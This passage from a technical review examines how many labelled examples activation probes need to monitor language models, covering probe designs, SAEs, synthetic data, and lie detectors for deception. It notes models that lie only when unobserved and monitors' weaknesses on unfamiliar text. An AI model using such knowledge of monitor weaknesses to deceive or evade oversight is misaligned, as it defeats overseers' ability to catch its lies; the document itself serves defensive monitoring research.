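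Instruction following might be harder to learn in every setting, or it might consist of several things that a probe has to learn separately. The second possibility is plausible because the evaluation sets contain different kinds of failure to follow an instruction. One contains needless refusals, another contains replies that contradict a document the user supplied, and another contains replies that answer the previous question again.

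Checkervarty's coverage test distinguishes the two explanations. Each training sample belongs to one kind of conversation, and each evaluation set covers one kind. For each evaluation set, the test compares learning curves for three training sets: samples of the same kind only, a mixture of all kinds, and the mixture without that kind. Checkervarty also trains a probe on one kind and scores it on samples of the others. The table gives median results for generated samples, with results for real samples in parentheses.

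| Concept | Half-gain size, own kind only | Half-gain size, all kinds mixed | AUROC on the other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation (4 kinds) | 7 (12) | 8 (16) | 0.98 (0.87) |
| Harmful reply (4 kinds) | 7 (9) | 18 (20) | 0.86 (0.75) |
| Instruction following (6 kinds) | 11 (17) | 117 (75) | 0.80 (0.59) |

The concepts have similar half-gain sizes, 7 to 11 generated samples, when probes are trained on one kind of sample at a time. They differ much more when the kinds are mixed. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation already recognises the others, so every sample in the mixture helps with every evaluation set. For instruction following, much of the mixture doesn't help with a given set. If six kinds didn't help one another at all, only one sample in six would help with a given set, and the mixture would need six times as many samples as a single kind. Checkervarty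 measured a median ratio of 5.3, though individual ratios ranged from 1.1 to 266.

Removing a set's own kind from the mixture showed the same pattern. The remaining kinds still produced 95% of the gain for high-stakes situations and 90% for harmful replies, but only 67% for instruction following. On a logarithmic scale, coverage accounts for 79% of the gap in half-gain size between instruction following and the other two concepts on generated samples, and 66% on real ones. The agreement between real and generated samples is the study's most persuasive result, because it rules out the generators as the cause.

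The test is also relevant to whether a concept has a single direction. Checkervarty computed a difference-in-means direction for each kind and found that these directions were nearly orthogonal for all three concepts. For the high-stakes concept, one kind's direction still classified the other kinds with an AUROC of 0.95. Easy transfer between kinds is therefore not evidence that they share one direction.

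For budgeting, Checkervarty offers a rule of thumb. With K kinds and a transfer AUROC of T, the mixture needs about

1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many samples as one kind alone. The multiplier is 1 when transfer is perfect and K when it is at chance. On real samples it came within a factor of two of the measured ratio for 12 of 14 evaluation sets, but on generated samples for only 8 of 13. For instruction following, T = 0.80 gives a multiplier of 3. Applied to 11 samples per kind, that suggests a half-gain size of 33 for the mixture, where the measured median was 117. A researcher with no real conversations has only the generated figure to go on, and should treat the result as a lower guess.

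The number of examples a probe needs thus depends on the kinds of text it must handle. A probe trained on real examples of needless refusals performed near chance on every other kind of instruction failure. Someone with 100 labels should list the kinds of text the probe will be used on, and label some examples of each before labelling more of any one kind.

### Ten examples per dataset or 800

An earlier result on truthfulness suggests that probes need much less data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained probes to tell correct from incorrect answers on 41 datasets at once, then tested them on tasks not used in training. Training on ten examples per dataset worked about as well as training on 800.

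The two studies agree if examples are counted separately for each kind of data. Liu and colleagues used ten examples from each of 41 datasets, or 410 examples across 14 types of task, and Checkervarty found that about ten examples of a single kind gave half the gain. When Liu and colleagues trained a logistic probe on one dataset, TruthfulQA, it scored 82% there and averaged 54% elsewhere, where guessing gives 50%. Training on all 41 datasets raised accuracy on unfamiliar tasks to 69%. More examples of the kinds already in the training data added almost nothing, but adding examples from the test datasets themselves raised accuracy to 79%.

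The difference in means reached 70% on unfamiliar tasks and only 72% when its training data included examples from the test datasets. It gained less from those examples than fitted probes did, perhaps because it can't adjust its direction to the quirks of a dataset as they can.

Ten examples per dataset worked as well as 800, but both gave only about 70% accuracy, which is far below what a monitor needs. The flat curve at that level means that more examples of the same kinds don't help, even though ten aren't enough for monitoring. Liu and colleagues' method also uses 100 validation examples per dataset to choose which parts of the model to read. These add 4,100 labels, ten times the 410 used for training.

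Researchers still disagree about whether one direction represents all kinds of truthfulness. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on different tasks find unrelated directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five types of truth. However, a probe trained on lies told where the usual expectation is inverted scored an AUROC of about 0.28 on those types, well below guessing. A probe trained on all the domains together worked on all of them, so a shared direction can exist even when training on any single domain fails to find it.

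### When the need runs to thousands

Probes may also appear to need few labels because the datasets are easy. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found that on several public safety datasets a probe was close to its best performance with 32 labels, and that the words alone were often enough to predict the label. They built six harder datasets from contrast pairs that share every word except the ones that decide the label. For example, a true statement that a man served in the United States Army is paired with a false one that names the Marine Corps instead. They trained probes on 20 models with 32 to a million labels.

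On the truth dataset, a probe that reads every layer and every token had a half-gain size of 8,200 labels on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, and 240 on the largest, with 72 billion. Writing E for 1 − AUROC, N for billions of parameters and D for the number of labels, Wu and Wei summarise the curves as

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

where E(N) is the error that remains with unlimited labels and B is a constant, 3,400 for this family. The half-gain size is B/√N. For the 7-billion model the formula gives an AUROC of about 0.53 with 100 labels and 0.86 with 10,000. It is only approximate, with a typical error of 0.03, and B was as low as 400 in another model family.

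Larger models needed fewer labels even though they are wider, and having more dimensions per example would be expected to raise the number needed. The concept must therefore become easier to read faster than the width grows. Checkervarty, by contrast, attributed only 1–2% of the variance in half-gain size to the probed model. The square-root rule predicts a roughly fivefold difference between the 1-billion and 27-billion models in that study, but such noisy fits could partly hide it. The smaller models' curves did tend to keep rising for longer.

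The truth dataset is also a demanding test of coverage, because Wu and Wei tested on whole relations, such as birthplace or military branch, that they had kept out of training. The large number of labels needed may be partly due to this split rather than to the closely matched wording.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) probes six models for whether they need an outside tool to answer. Probes trained on 90 labels reached AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89, and those trained on 900 reached 0.89 to 0.96. Ninety labels would be enough for a pilot study, but using all 900 reduced the gap to a perfect AUROC by about 40% or more.

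### Labels that the sample sizes leave out

Checkervarty's curves start at 10 training samples, but training in the main experiment also relied on a separate labelled development set. Each run lasted up to 200 passes over the data and stopped according to the score on that set. The set held 1,908 conversations for high-stakes situations, 290 for harmful replies and 404 for instruction following, so a "10-sample" probe for harmful replies depended on 300 labels.

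Those development labels would have been more useful as training data. In the check on real samples, Checkervarty trained on the development conversations and used a generated set to decide when to stop. With 170 real conversations, the average AUROC was 0.94 for high-stakes situations, 0.95 for harmful replies and 0.93 for instruction following, each higher than the corresponding average with 590 generated samples. The development conversations have an advantage because they come from the same sources as the evaluation sets, but a researcher who has such labels would also have that advantage.

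Language models also made most of the labels. GPT-4o rated the high-stakes conversations, and pairs of language-model judges confirmed the labels for the other two concepts, with a manual check of 30–40% of those samples. A later audit by another model rejected about a fifth of the contested samples in one high-stakes set. Labelling errors can make a learning curve flatten early and appear saturated.

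The ordering covers three concepts and is based mainly on one probe design. The number of labels needed can vary considerably with the design. On a 32-billion-parameter model, Wu and Wei found that a simple logistic probe on the last token did better than their all-layer probe with fewer than about 9,100 labels and worse with more, so the simpler probe is the safer choice with a few hundred labels.

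## Comparisons of methods on the same small training sets

A researcher with 50 labelled texts can average their activations, fit a penalised probe to them, or use the texts to search an existing SAE for latents that track the concept. The learning curves above mostly follow one probe design at a time, so they don't show which option makes the best use of the labels. A fair comparison requires giving every method the same training texts and evaluating them all on the same test.

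### Adding SAE probes to the toolkit

There is good reason to expect SAEs to help when labels are scarce, because many directions in the raw activations will fit a handful of examples, whereas if the SAE's dictionary already contains the concept, the probe only has to find the right entries. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* under four kinds of difficulty: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and a shift between the training and test texts.

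They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical, and whether ChatGPT wrote a text. Every method read the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection, and had about 16,000, 131,000 or a million latents. An SAE probe took three steps:

1. Run the SAE's encoder on every training activation.
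2. For each latent, subtract its average strength on the negatives from its average strength on the positives, and keep the 16 or 128 latents with the largest differences in either direction.
3. Fit a logistic probe to those latents, with a penalty that pushes many of the weights to zero.

The five baselines were a logistic probe with a ridge penalty, a logistic probe on the activations' principal components, a nearest-neighbour classifier, a collection of small decision trees (XGBoost) and a small neural network. Each had ten possible settings. For the scarcity test, Kantamneni and colleagues used 20 training sizes between 2 and 1,024 examples, and test sets that averaged 1,945 examples.

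Kantamneni and colleagues simulated two practitioners. The first picks the baseline with the best validation AUROC and is scored on that baseline's test AUROC. The second does the same but can also pick an SAE probe. Suppose the best baseline is a logistic probe that gets 0.88 in validation and 0.85 on the test set, while an SAE probe gets 0.90 and 0.83. The second practitioner picks the SAE probe and gets a test AUROC 0.02 lower than the first's. Comparing the best test scores instead would favour whichever method had the most versions.

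Access to SAE probes did not improve average performance across the 113 tasks at any of the 20 training sizes. The result was the same on Llama-3.1-8B, with SAEs from a different collection. With up to 1,024 examples per task, the practitioner with access to SAE probes picked one on 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average than the practitioner without access.

With very few training examples, many methods get a perfect validation score, and the tie-breaking rule always picks an SAE probe. The second practitioner therefore uses SAE probes by default, which makes the test close to a direct comparison between an SAE probe and a baseline. The SAE probes didn't outperform the baselines on average here either. They helped on some individual tasks, but a practitioner with six labels has no spare data to identify them.

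One plausible reason for the failure is that choosing latents also requires labels. The probe no longer has to search a continuous space, but the same few examples must be used to choose 16 or 128 SAE latents from as many as a million. The latents may also not match the concept being probed. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English sentences but only 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, because it doesn't respond to the French phrase.

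SAE probes looked better when they could use the whole text. On 60 of the tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues took each latent's maximum over all tokens, and the SAE probes beat the last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% with last-token latents. That fell to 8.7% when the baselines included an attention probe, which also uses the whole text and learns how much weight to give each token as well as which direction to use. These percentages don't come from the scarce-data experiment, and an attention probe has twice as many weights to learn as a plain one, so it may not do as well with 50 labels.

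### Asking the model a question first

Researchers can also ask a chat model whether a text contains harassment, which requires no labels. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) compared this approach with three kinds of probe on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tasks were detecting harassment and violence in expert-labelled passages, detecting the model's own wrong answers to difficult factual questions, and telling positive from negative film reviews.

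The zero-shot method asks the model a yes-or-no question and compares the scores it assigns to "yes" and "no". The plain probe is a logistic probe on the last token of the passage. The SAE probe takes each latent's maximum over the passage and uses the 1,000 latents that differ most between the classes. Prompted probing appends the yes-or-no question to the passage and trains a logistic probe on the final activation, just before the model answers.

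Prompted probing needed the fewest labels overall. It outperformed the plain probe most when labels were scarce, and the SAE probe matched it when labels were plentiful. With enough training data, any of the probes could beat the zero-shot answer. The difference was largest for the model's own factual errors, where all the probes did much better.

Tillman and Mossing suggest that the question makes the model gather information about the concept from across the passage into the last token's activation. In the noise formula from the statistical theory, this would make the signal vector s longer. If the question doubled the length of s and left the noise unchanged, r would fall to a quarter, and so would the number of examples needed to reach a given cosine. Without the question, the last token's activation in a long passage may contain little information about a threat made 300 words earlier.

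A prompted probe needs fewer labels than a plain probe but more computation each time the monitor runs. A plain probe reads activations that the model has already computed, while a prompted probe requires running the model over the conversation again. Suppose a monitor checks a 2,000-token conversation for ten kinds of harm, with a 40-token question for each. If part of each question comes before the conversation, the model has to process the conversation ten times, for a total of about 20,000 tokens. If the whole question comes afterwards, the ten checks can share one pass over the conversation, and the total is 2,400 tokens. Tillman and Mossing found that putting the whole question after the conversation worked almost as well.

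Putting 1 to 32 labelled examples in the prompt did not improve on the zero-shot answers, and on harassment and violence it tended to make them worse. The passages often run to hundreds of tokens, so the prompts became very long. Combining the prompt with SAE latents worked little better than either alone.

The SAE probe beat the plain probe on most of these tasks, which seems to contradict the findings of Kantamneni and colleagues. But the SAE probe used every token while the plain probe used only the last, and the comparison included no attention probe. Much of the SAE probe's advantage may therefore come from using more of the text. On film reviews, where the last token already summarises the sentiment well, the pooled SAE probe did worse than the plain probe when labels were few, which fits this explanation.

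Prompted probes also generalized better to unfamiliar texts. Tillman and Mossing trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages, and trained probes on one conversation format and tested them on another. For a given score on familiar texts, prompted probes did at least as well as plain ones on unfamiliar texts in all four comparisons, while SAE probes did worse than plain ones in two.

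The zero-shot results are probably too low, since the model answered without reasoning first and Tillman and Mossing put little work into wording the question. Someone with 20 labels should first use them to check whether asking the model a well-written question works well enough.

### Detection and steering from 144 examples

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on 500 concepts at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of them positive. A language model wrote the positive texts for less than a cent per concept. The roughly 72 test texts per concept included difficult negatives that use a related word in a different sense.

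For steering, another language model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection AUROC | Steering score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
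| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking or instructing a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with the 144 labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The difference in means and the linear probe detected concepts equally well, but the difference in means was more than twice as good for steering. The same pattern appeared in the toy example of true and formal sentences, where the probe's direction mixed in a second concept. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction both to detect the concept and to make the model more likely to write the positive examples. It steered far better than the other directions, but not as well as instructing the model.

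The SAE scored only 0.695 on detection partly because of its labels. The concepts in the test were published descriptions of SAE latents, mostly written by language models, and some describe their latent badly. When Wu and colleagues chose the best latent using the training texts instead of the descriptions, detection rose to 0.917, but steering didn't improve.

The detection scores are weaker evidence about internal directions than they seem. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, so most of these concepts are easy to spot from vocabulary. Only 0.03 separates word counts from the best direction, which leaves little room to rank the methods in between.

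Wu and colleagues varied the number of training texts only for ReFT-r1, from 6 to 144, on ten concepts. Scores at the earlier layers rose with more data and then levelled off, but the trend was unclear for detection on the larger model. Because they didn't vary the amount of data for the other methods, the experiment can't show whether the difference in means would still beat the SAE with six examples instead of 144.

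An SAE might also be used to clean up a labelled direction instead of replacing it, by encoding the activations, dropping the latents unrelated to the concept, and averaging what is left. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chalnev and colleagues in which SAEs helped find better steering vectors. Whether such filtering reduces the number of labels needed depends on how much of the concept it removes. In the earlier example with r = 25, suppose the filter removes three quarters of the noise but also removes part of the true vector, so that the remaining part has a cosine of 0.8 with the whole. With 10 pairs, filtering raises the expected cosine from 0.53 to 0.57. With 100 pairs, it lowers the expected cosine from 0.89 to 0.76, and adding more pairs can never raise it above 0.8. On these assumptions, the filter is worth using only with fewer than about 17 pairs.

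### Covariance, and why nonlinear probes can look too good

Some papers report that a small neural network reads a concept better than any linear probe. With limited data, this can happen because the linear probe was badly estimated. The clearest case is linear discriminant analysis, which corrects the difference in means for the way activations vary within each class:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each coordinate varies within a class and how the coordinates vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. In the toy example, the activations within each class vary only with formality, along (1, 1). With a tiny constant added so that Σ can be inverted, the correction turns the difference in means from (1, 0) to (1, −1), the direction that separated every sentence.

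The trouble is the size of Σ. For d = 3,072 it has 4.7 million separate entries. With 200 examples in 4,096 dimensions, the estimated matrix shows no variation at all in at least 3,898 directions, so it has no inverse. Even with more examples than dimensions, the estimate is distorted. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, illustrate this with data whose true variance is 1 in every direction. With n examples, the estimated variances spread over the range from

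(1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))²

For d = 3,072 and 20,000 examples, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance range from about 0.37 to 1.94 even when the true variance is 1 in every direction. The inverse covariance then gives the most weight to the directions whose variance was underestimated by chance.

Shrinkage is the usual remedy. It replaces the estimate with a mixture,

Σ_α = (1 − α)Σ + αmI

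where m is the average variance and I is the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. At α = 0 this is ordinary discriminant analysis, and at α = 1 it gives the difference in means. Choosing α thus amounts to deciding how far to trust the estimated covariance, and with few examples the answer should be not very far.

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) compared methods for telling factual from hallucinated text, using three models and three datasets. The average AUROC was 0.834 for the difference in means and 0.952 for a ridge-penalised logistic probe. Discriminant analysis with shrinkage reached 0.920, which closed 73% of the gap between them. A neural network with one hidden layer came within 0.002 of the logistic probe in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

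In the same experiments, a neural network appeared to beat a logistic probe only because the probe's penalty was too weak. On the chat versions of the models, the network scored 0.950 and the weakly penalized probe 0.935, so the network seemed to be picking up something nonlinear. With a penalty a thousand times stronger, the logistic probe scored 0.957. The datasets had between 4,135 and 20,000 examples, so the problem isn't confined to tiny samples.

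The most useful result for small training sets is that a low-rank probe, limited to three directions that vary strongly with the label, beat the full logistic probe with 200 labels or fewer. From 500 labels, the full probe was better. The first of the three directions is the difference in means. Lee and colleagues also steered one model along the difference in means and along the logistic probe's weights. The difference in means was again the better direction for steering, although it was the weaker classifier. It moved the model's accuracy on a truthfulness test by 5.8 points across the range of strengths they tried, while the logistic probe's weights had a weaker and irregular effect.

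These numbers apply to ready-made pairs of factual and hallucinated texts. In a pilot test on answers that a model had generated itself, the direction found with those pairs had an AUROC of 0.477, slightly worse than guessing.

Bhandari and colleagues checked the covariance explanation on models' own answers to trivia questions. They appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer and trained probes to tell whether the word was right. For Llama-3.2-3B, discriminant analysis had a test AUROC of 0.557 with 20,000 examples and 0.610 with 1.22 million. A neural network trained on the full data scored 0.687. Estimating the covariance from all the data cut the network's lead from 0.130 to 0.076. For Qwen2.5-3B, the same change cut the lead from 0.133 to 0.100.

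Shrinkage made almost no difference on the full data, as expected with hundreds of examples per dimension, and the network still performed better. So a poorly estimated covariance explained only 41% of the apparent advantage on one model and 25% on the other.

The labelling scheme may account for some of what remains. The positives are correct answers followed by "True" and wrong answers followed by "False". If the model represented correctness and the appended word as two separate directions, the positives would sit at two opposite corners of a square and the negatives at the other two, so no straight line could separate them. A neural network could still separate them by combining the two signals. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their networks may be doing this, in which case the concept could be perfectly linear and the nonlinearity would come from how the examples were labelled.

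### Where SAEs have an advantage

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a case where SAE probes did beat other probes. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to filter names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses out of people's messages to its AI agents. For privacy reasons, Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained the probes only on synthetic messages in English and Japanese, then tested them on real ones. The probes used activations from Llama 3.1 8B, which ran alongside the main model.

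On the real messages, SAE probes found more of the personal data than plain probes or attention probes did, and their performance dropped less from synthetic to real text. The SAE probes reached an F1 score (which combines missed items and false alarms) of 96%, while the same Llama model reached 51% when prompted to do the task. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes.

A fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, did as well as the SAE probes at marking the exact extent of each item and better at finding at least half of it. On English data alone, plain probes beat SAE probes on the synthetic messages. Goodfire lists several possible reasons why its results differ from those of Kantamneni and colleagues, including a larger shift between training and test data, a smaller dictionary, and the Japanese text, which Llama handles less well. Its SAE was also trained on Japanese web text, so it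 may have supplied knowledge of Japanese that the labelled messages lacked. The report doesn't give the number of training messages, so it can't show that SAEs reduce the number of labels needed.

These comparisons all start from a labelled concept, so they aren't evidence against using SAEs to discover concepts, which Peng and colleagues defend. Goodfire adds that a company with dozens of compliance rules may lack the resources to write a training set for each.

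Kantamneni and colleagues did some small-scale work on discovery, using latents to find flaws in two datasets. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, the best latent responded mainly to punctuation, and this led them to notice that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop. They later found that running an ordinary logistic probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text revealed the same flaw. In a well-known set of sentences labelled for grammar, a single latent and a logistic probe both revealed ungrammatical sentences marked as correct. The latent was much more accurate on the mislabelled sentences than the probe, which had learned from the wrong labels. A ready-made latent can't learn labelling errors in this way, which is useful when a dataset is too small for errors to average out.

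### The comparisons side by side

| Method | Labels used | Result | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE probes added to five baselines | 2 to 1,024 per task | No average gain at any size | 113 tasks, Gemma-2-9B (Kantamneni and colleagues) |
| Zero-shot question | None | Strong baseline, but well below probes on the model's own factual errors | Four tasks, GPT-4o (Tillman and Mossing) |
| Probe read after a question | Varied | Needed the fewest labels overall; requires an extra pass at run time | Same |
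| Difference in means | 144 per concept | Detection 0.942, steering 0.239 | 500 concepts, Gemma-2 (Wu and colleagues) |
| Best SAE latent | 144 per concept | Detection 0.917, steering 0.157 | Same |
| Low-rank probe against logistic probe | 200 or fewer; 500 or more | Low-rank probe ahead; logistic probe ahead | Paired factual and hallucinated texts (Lee and colleagues) |
| Discriminant analysis | 20,000; 1.22 million | AUROC 0.557; 0.610 | Trivia answers, Llama-3.2-3B (Bhandari and colleagues) |
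| SAE probe | Synthetic messages, number not given | Ahead of other probes on real messages; level with or behind a fine-tuned model | Personal data in English and Japanese (Goodfire) |

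## Probes for rare behaviour: few positives and synthetic examples

A company that wants to catch its model lying to users may have millions of ordinary conversations and only three confirmed lies. Most of the comparisons above don't cover this case because they reduce the number of positive and negative examples together. The lies may be rare because training has removed most of them, or because the model lies only when nobody is likely to notice. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) mention both possibilities in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, but focus mainly on the second.

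### What extra negatives add

Tyagi and Heimersheim trained each probe twice, once with equal numbers of positives and negatives and once with all available negatives. The first task was to tell spam from ordinary email using the activations of Gemma-2-9B, with 1,750 negatives. The second task used MASK, a benchmark whose prompts pressure a model to lie. Llama-3.3-70B generated the answers itself, and 340 honest ones served as negatives.

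They compared 13 probe designs, including logistic, attention and SAE probes, and a cosine probe that compares a text with the average of each class. They fixed the settings in advance for the main results, since someone with three positive examples can't spare any for validation. The table gives the change from using all the negatives, averaged over the five designs with the highest AUROC.

| Test texts | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in share caught at 1% false alarms |
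|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Email | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| Text messages, after training on email | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
| Text messages, after training on email | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

So extra negatives help when positives are very scarce and the new texts resemble the training texts. They gave no clear benefit on text messages, perhaps because training on 1,750 emails mostly fits a probe to ordinary email. The averages are also slightly too high, because they cover the best five of the 13 designs, and a researcher with three positives can't tell in advance which five those will be.

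Tyagi and Heimersheim repeated the spam task on Qwen3 models of different sizes. Probes on larger models tended to need fewer positives, as Wu and Wei found for labels in general, but there were exceptions. On text messages, for example, some probes did better on the 1.7-billion-parameter model than on the 4-billion one.

### Why the gain is limited

The difference in means shows where such a gain can come from. Each class average has its own noise. If the activations in each class have total variance V, the noise in the difference has total variance

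V × (1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With 5 of each, this is 0.400V. With 5 positives and 1,750 negatives it is 0.201V, and with unlimited negatives it would be 0.200V. The positives' own noise remains, so no number of negatives can do more than halve the total. Five positives with 1,750 negatives are worth about as much as ten of each.

The next table applies this to the earlier example with r = 25, for two classes three standard deviations apart. The noise term r/n becomes (r/2)(1/n₊ + 1/n₋), and the AUROC comes from the same Gaussian formula as before.

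| Positives | AUROC with equal negatives | AUROC with 1,750 negatives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| 150 | 0.98 | 0.98 | under 0.01 |

The calculated gains are close to the measured ones, but their size depends on the r and the distance chosen for the example, so the match in size may be luck. The decline in the gains after 50 positives is stronger evidence, because by then the direction is good enough that halving its noise hardly changes the ranking. Averaging out noise in the negatives could therefore explain most of what Tyagi and Heimersheim found, although none of their designs was a plain difference in means.

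The limit of one half assumes that both classes vary equally. Ordinary conversations cover many subjects and probably vary more than one narrow kind of misbehaviour. If their variance is three times as large, five positives and five negatives give a noise of 0.8V, and unlimited negatives would reduce it to 0.2V, a quarter as much.

Negatives are also needed to set a monitor's threshold, which is separate from finding the direction. A threshold that flags 1% of ordinary conversations has to be set using scores from ordinary conversations. With 1,750 held-out negatives, it depends on the 17 or 18 highest scores, and five negatives are too few to locate it.

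### Logistic probes with very unequal classes

A logistic probe can learn more from negatives than their average. Owen (2007), in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, held the positives fixed and let the number of negatives grow without limit. If the negatives are Gaussian with mean μ⁻ and covariance Σ⁻, the weights approach

w = (Σ⁻)⁻¹(x̄⁺ − μ⁻)

where x̄⁺ is the average of the positives. This is the formula for discriminant analysis, with the covariance taken from the negatives alone, so plentiful negatives improve the covariance estimate as well as the average. The benefit can exceed the halving of noise that the difference in means gets.

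In this limit, only the average of the positives matters. Owen tested this on a drug-discovery dataset with 608 active compounds among 29,812. Replacing all 608 with a single point at their average changed the offset a great deal but the other coefficients very little.

The theorem is only a rough guide to probes on language models. It requires negatives on every side of the positives' average, which is impossible with fewer negatives than dimensions. Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 dimensions and the honesty task had 340 negatives, so some hyperplane separates the classes perfectly and only the penalty keeps the weights finite. In Owen's limit, the positives' share of the total weight also shrinks to zero, but Tyagi and Heimersheim weighted the two classes equally in their logistic probes, so each of five positives counted as much as 350 negatives.

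Even where the theorem applies, the weights can approach their limit very slowly. Goldman and Zhang (2022), in *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, analysed the case of one Gaussian dimension. If the positives' mean lies z standard deviations from the negatives' mean, the number of negatives needed for a given precision grows in proportion to (z² + 1)e^(z²). For z = 3, a standard error of 0.1 requires about 8 million negatives by their variance formula, and 100 million by their own rough estimate. This matters more for claims about the exact weights than for detection, because positives that far from ordinary text are easy to spot.

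### Asking a language model for more positives

If the remaining noise comes from the positives, the obvious remedy is to add more of them. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave GPT-4o-mini between 1 and 10 real spam emails and asked it to write new ones in small batches. In each request, they included everything it had written so far and asked for emails with a different structure.

For the five best designs, doubling the number of positives in this way worked best, raising the AUROC by 0.026 and the share of positives caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by 10.4 points. Doubling the number of real emails gave roughly the same improvement. Averaged over all 13 designs, tripling worked best. Performance fell at 10 or 20 times the original number, particularly when there were very few real emails to start with.

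Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that the probes begin to overfit to the generator's style. Every synthetic email is a positive and every negative is a real email, so anything typical of GPT-4o-mini's writing predicts the label during training. Write g for the average shift that this style causes in the activations. If the positives grow u-fold, a share of 1 − 1/u of them is synthetic, and the difference in means moves by

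(1 − 1/u) × g

which is half of g at u = 2, 90% at u = 10 and 95% at u = 20. The positives' noise falls to 1/u of its original variance at best. The first doubling can remove half of it, while going from 10-fold to 20-fold can remove only another 5% of the original amount. The benefit comes early, and the bias stays.

The real benefit is even smaller if the new emails are near-copies of one another, and a manual check found that some were. Cosine probes, which depend directly on the class averages, got much worse when the dataset was greatly enlarged. SAE probes kept improving even at 20-fold enlargement, so the best amount of enlargement depends on the probe.

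GPT-4o-mini is also well equipped to write examples of spam. For a new kind of misbehaviour, a generator may write unrealistic examples, and people may be unable to check them.

### Synthetic training sets and a few real examples

A probe is less able to tell the classes apart by the generator's style if the same model writes both. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used one model this way for the high-stakes concept that Checkervarty later studied. They had GPT-4o generate high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then write texts about them in four languages, with varied lengths and tones. They discarded texts with ambiguous ratings and those that a word-counting classifier could sort too easily.

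Probes trained only on these texts, using activations from Llama-3.3-70B, reached a mean AUROC above 0.91 on six outside datasets, most of them real. McKenzie and colleagues then added labelled conversations from the development portions of four of the datasets. Adding as few as 32, half of them high-stakes, clearly improved the probes, and with enough of them the probes outperformed the best prompted language model.

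Training on the synthetic texts first and then on the real ones was much better than using the real samples alone when there were few of them, and it still helped a little with 256 real samples. It also worked slightly better than mixing the two sets. For someone with 16 real positives, this is the most practical method in the literature so far.

High stakes is a favourable concept to probe for, though, because probes for it transfer easily between kinds of conversation, as Checkervarty found. GPT-4o also labelled the training and evaluation texts, so part of the score may reflect agreement with how GPT-4o classifies high stakes. Manual labels on a subset mostly matched GPT-4o's.

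### Matching the text that the monitor will read

Another drawback of using synthetic answers to train a monitor of model behaviour is that the monitored model didn't write them. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested how much this matters for lie detectors. Their detectors were logistic probes on the last token at a middle layer. The main dataset, DolusChat, pairs a truthful and a deceptive answer to each of 65,000 prompts, neither written by the monitored model. For comparison, they prompted the monitored model to answer both truthfully and deceptively, and used a second model to check the results. About 90% of the prompts gave a usable pair.

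Detectors trained on other writers' answers did badly on the model's own answers. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, when set to catch nearly all lies, these detectors also flagged more than half of the truthful answers. Detectors trained on the 70-billion-parameter model's own answers could catch up to 90% of its lies while flagging few truthful answers.

A detector's training data needs to match the text it will be used on, and a model's own text is not always the better choice. The fewest false alarms came from training and testing on other writers' answers, which were shorter and may have given a cleaner signal. A detector trained on the 70-billion-parameter model's own answers also did poorly on other writers' answers. The elicited lies are only an approximate match for unprompted ones, since a model may not be in the same internal state when it lies on request.

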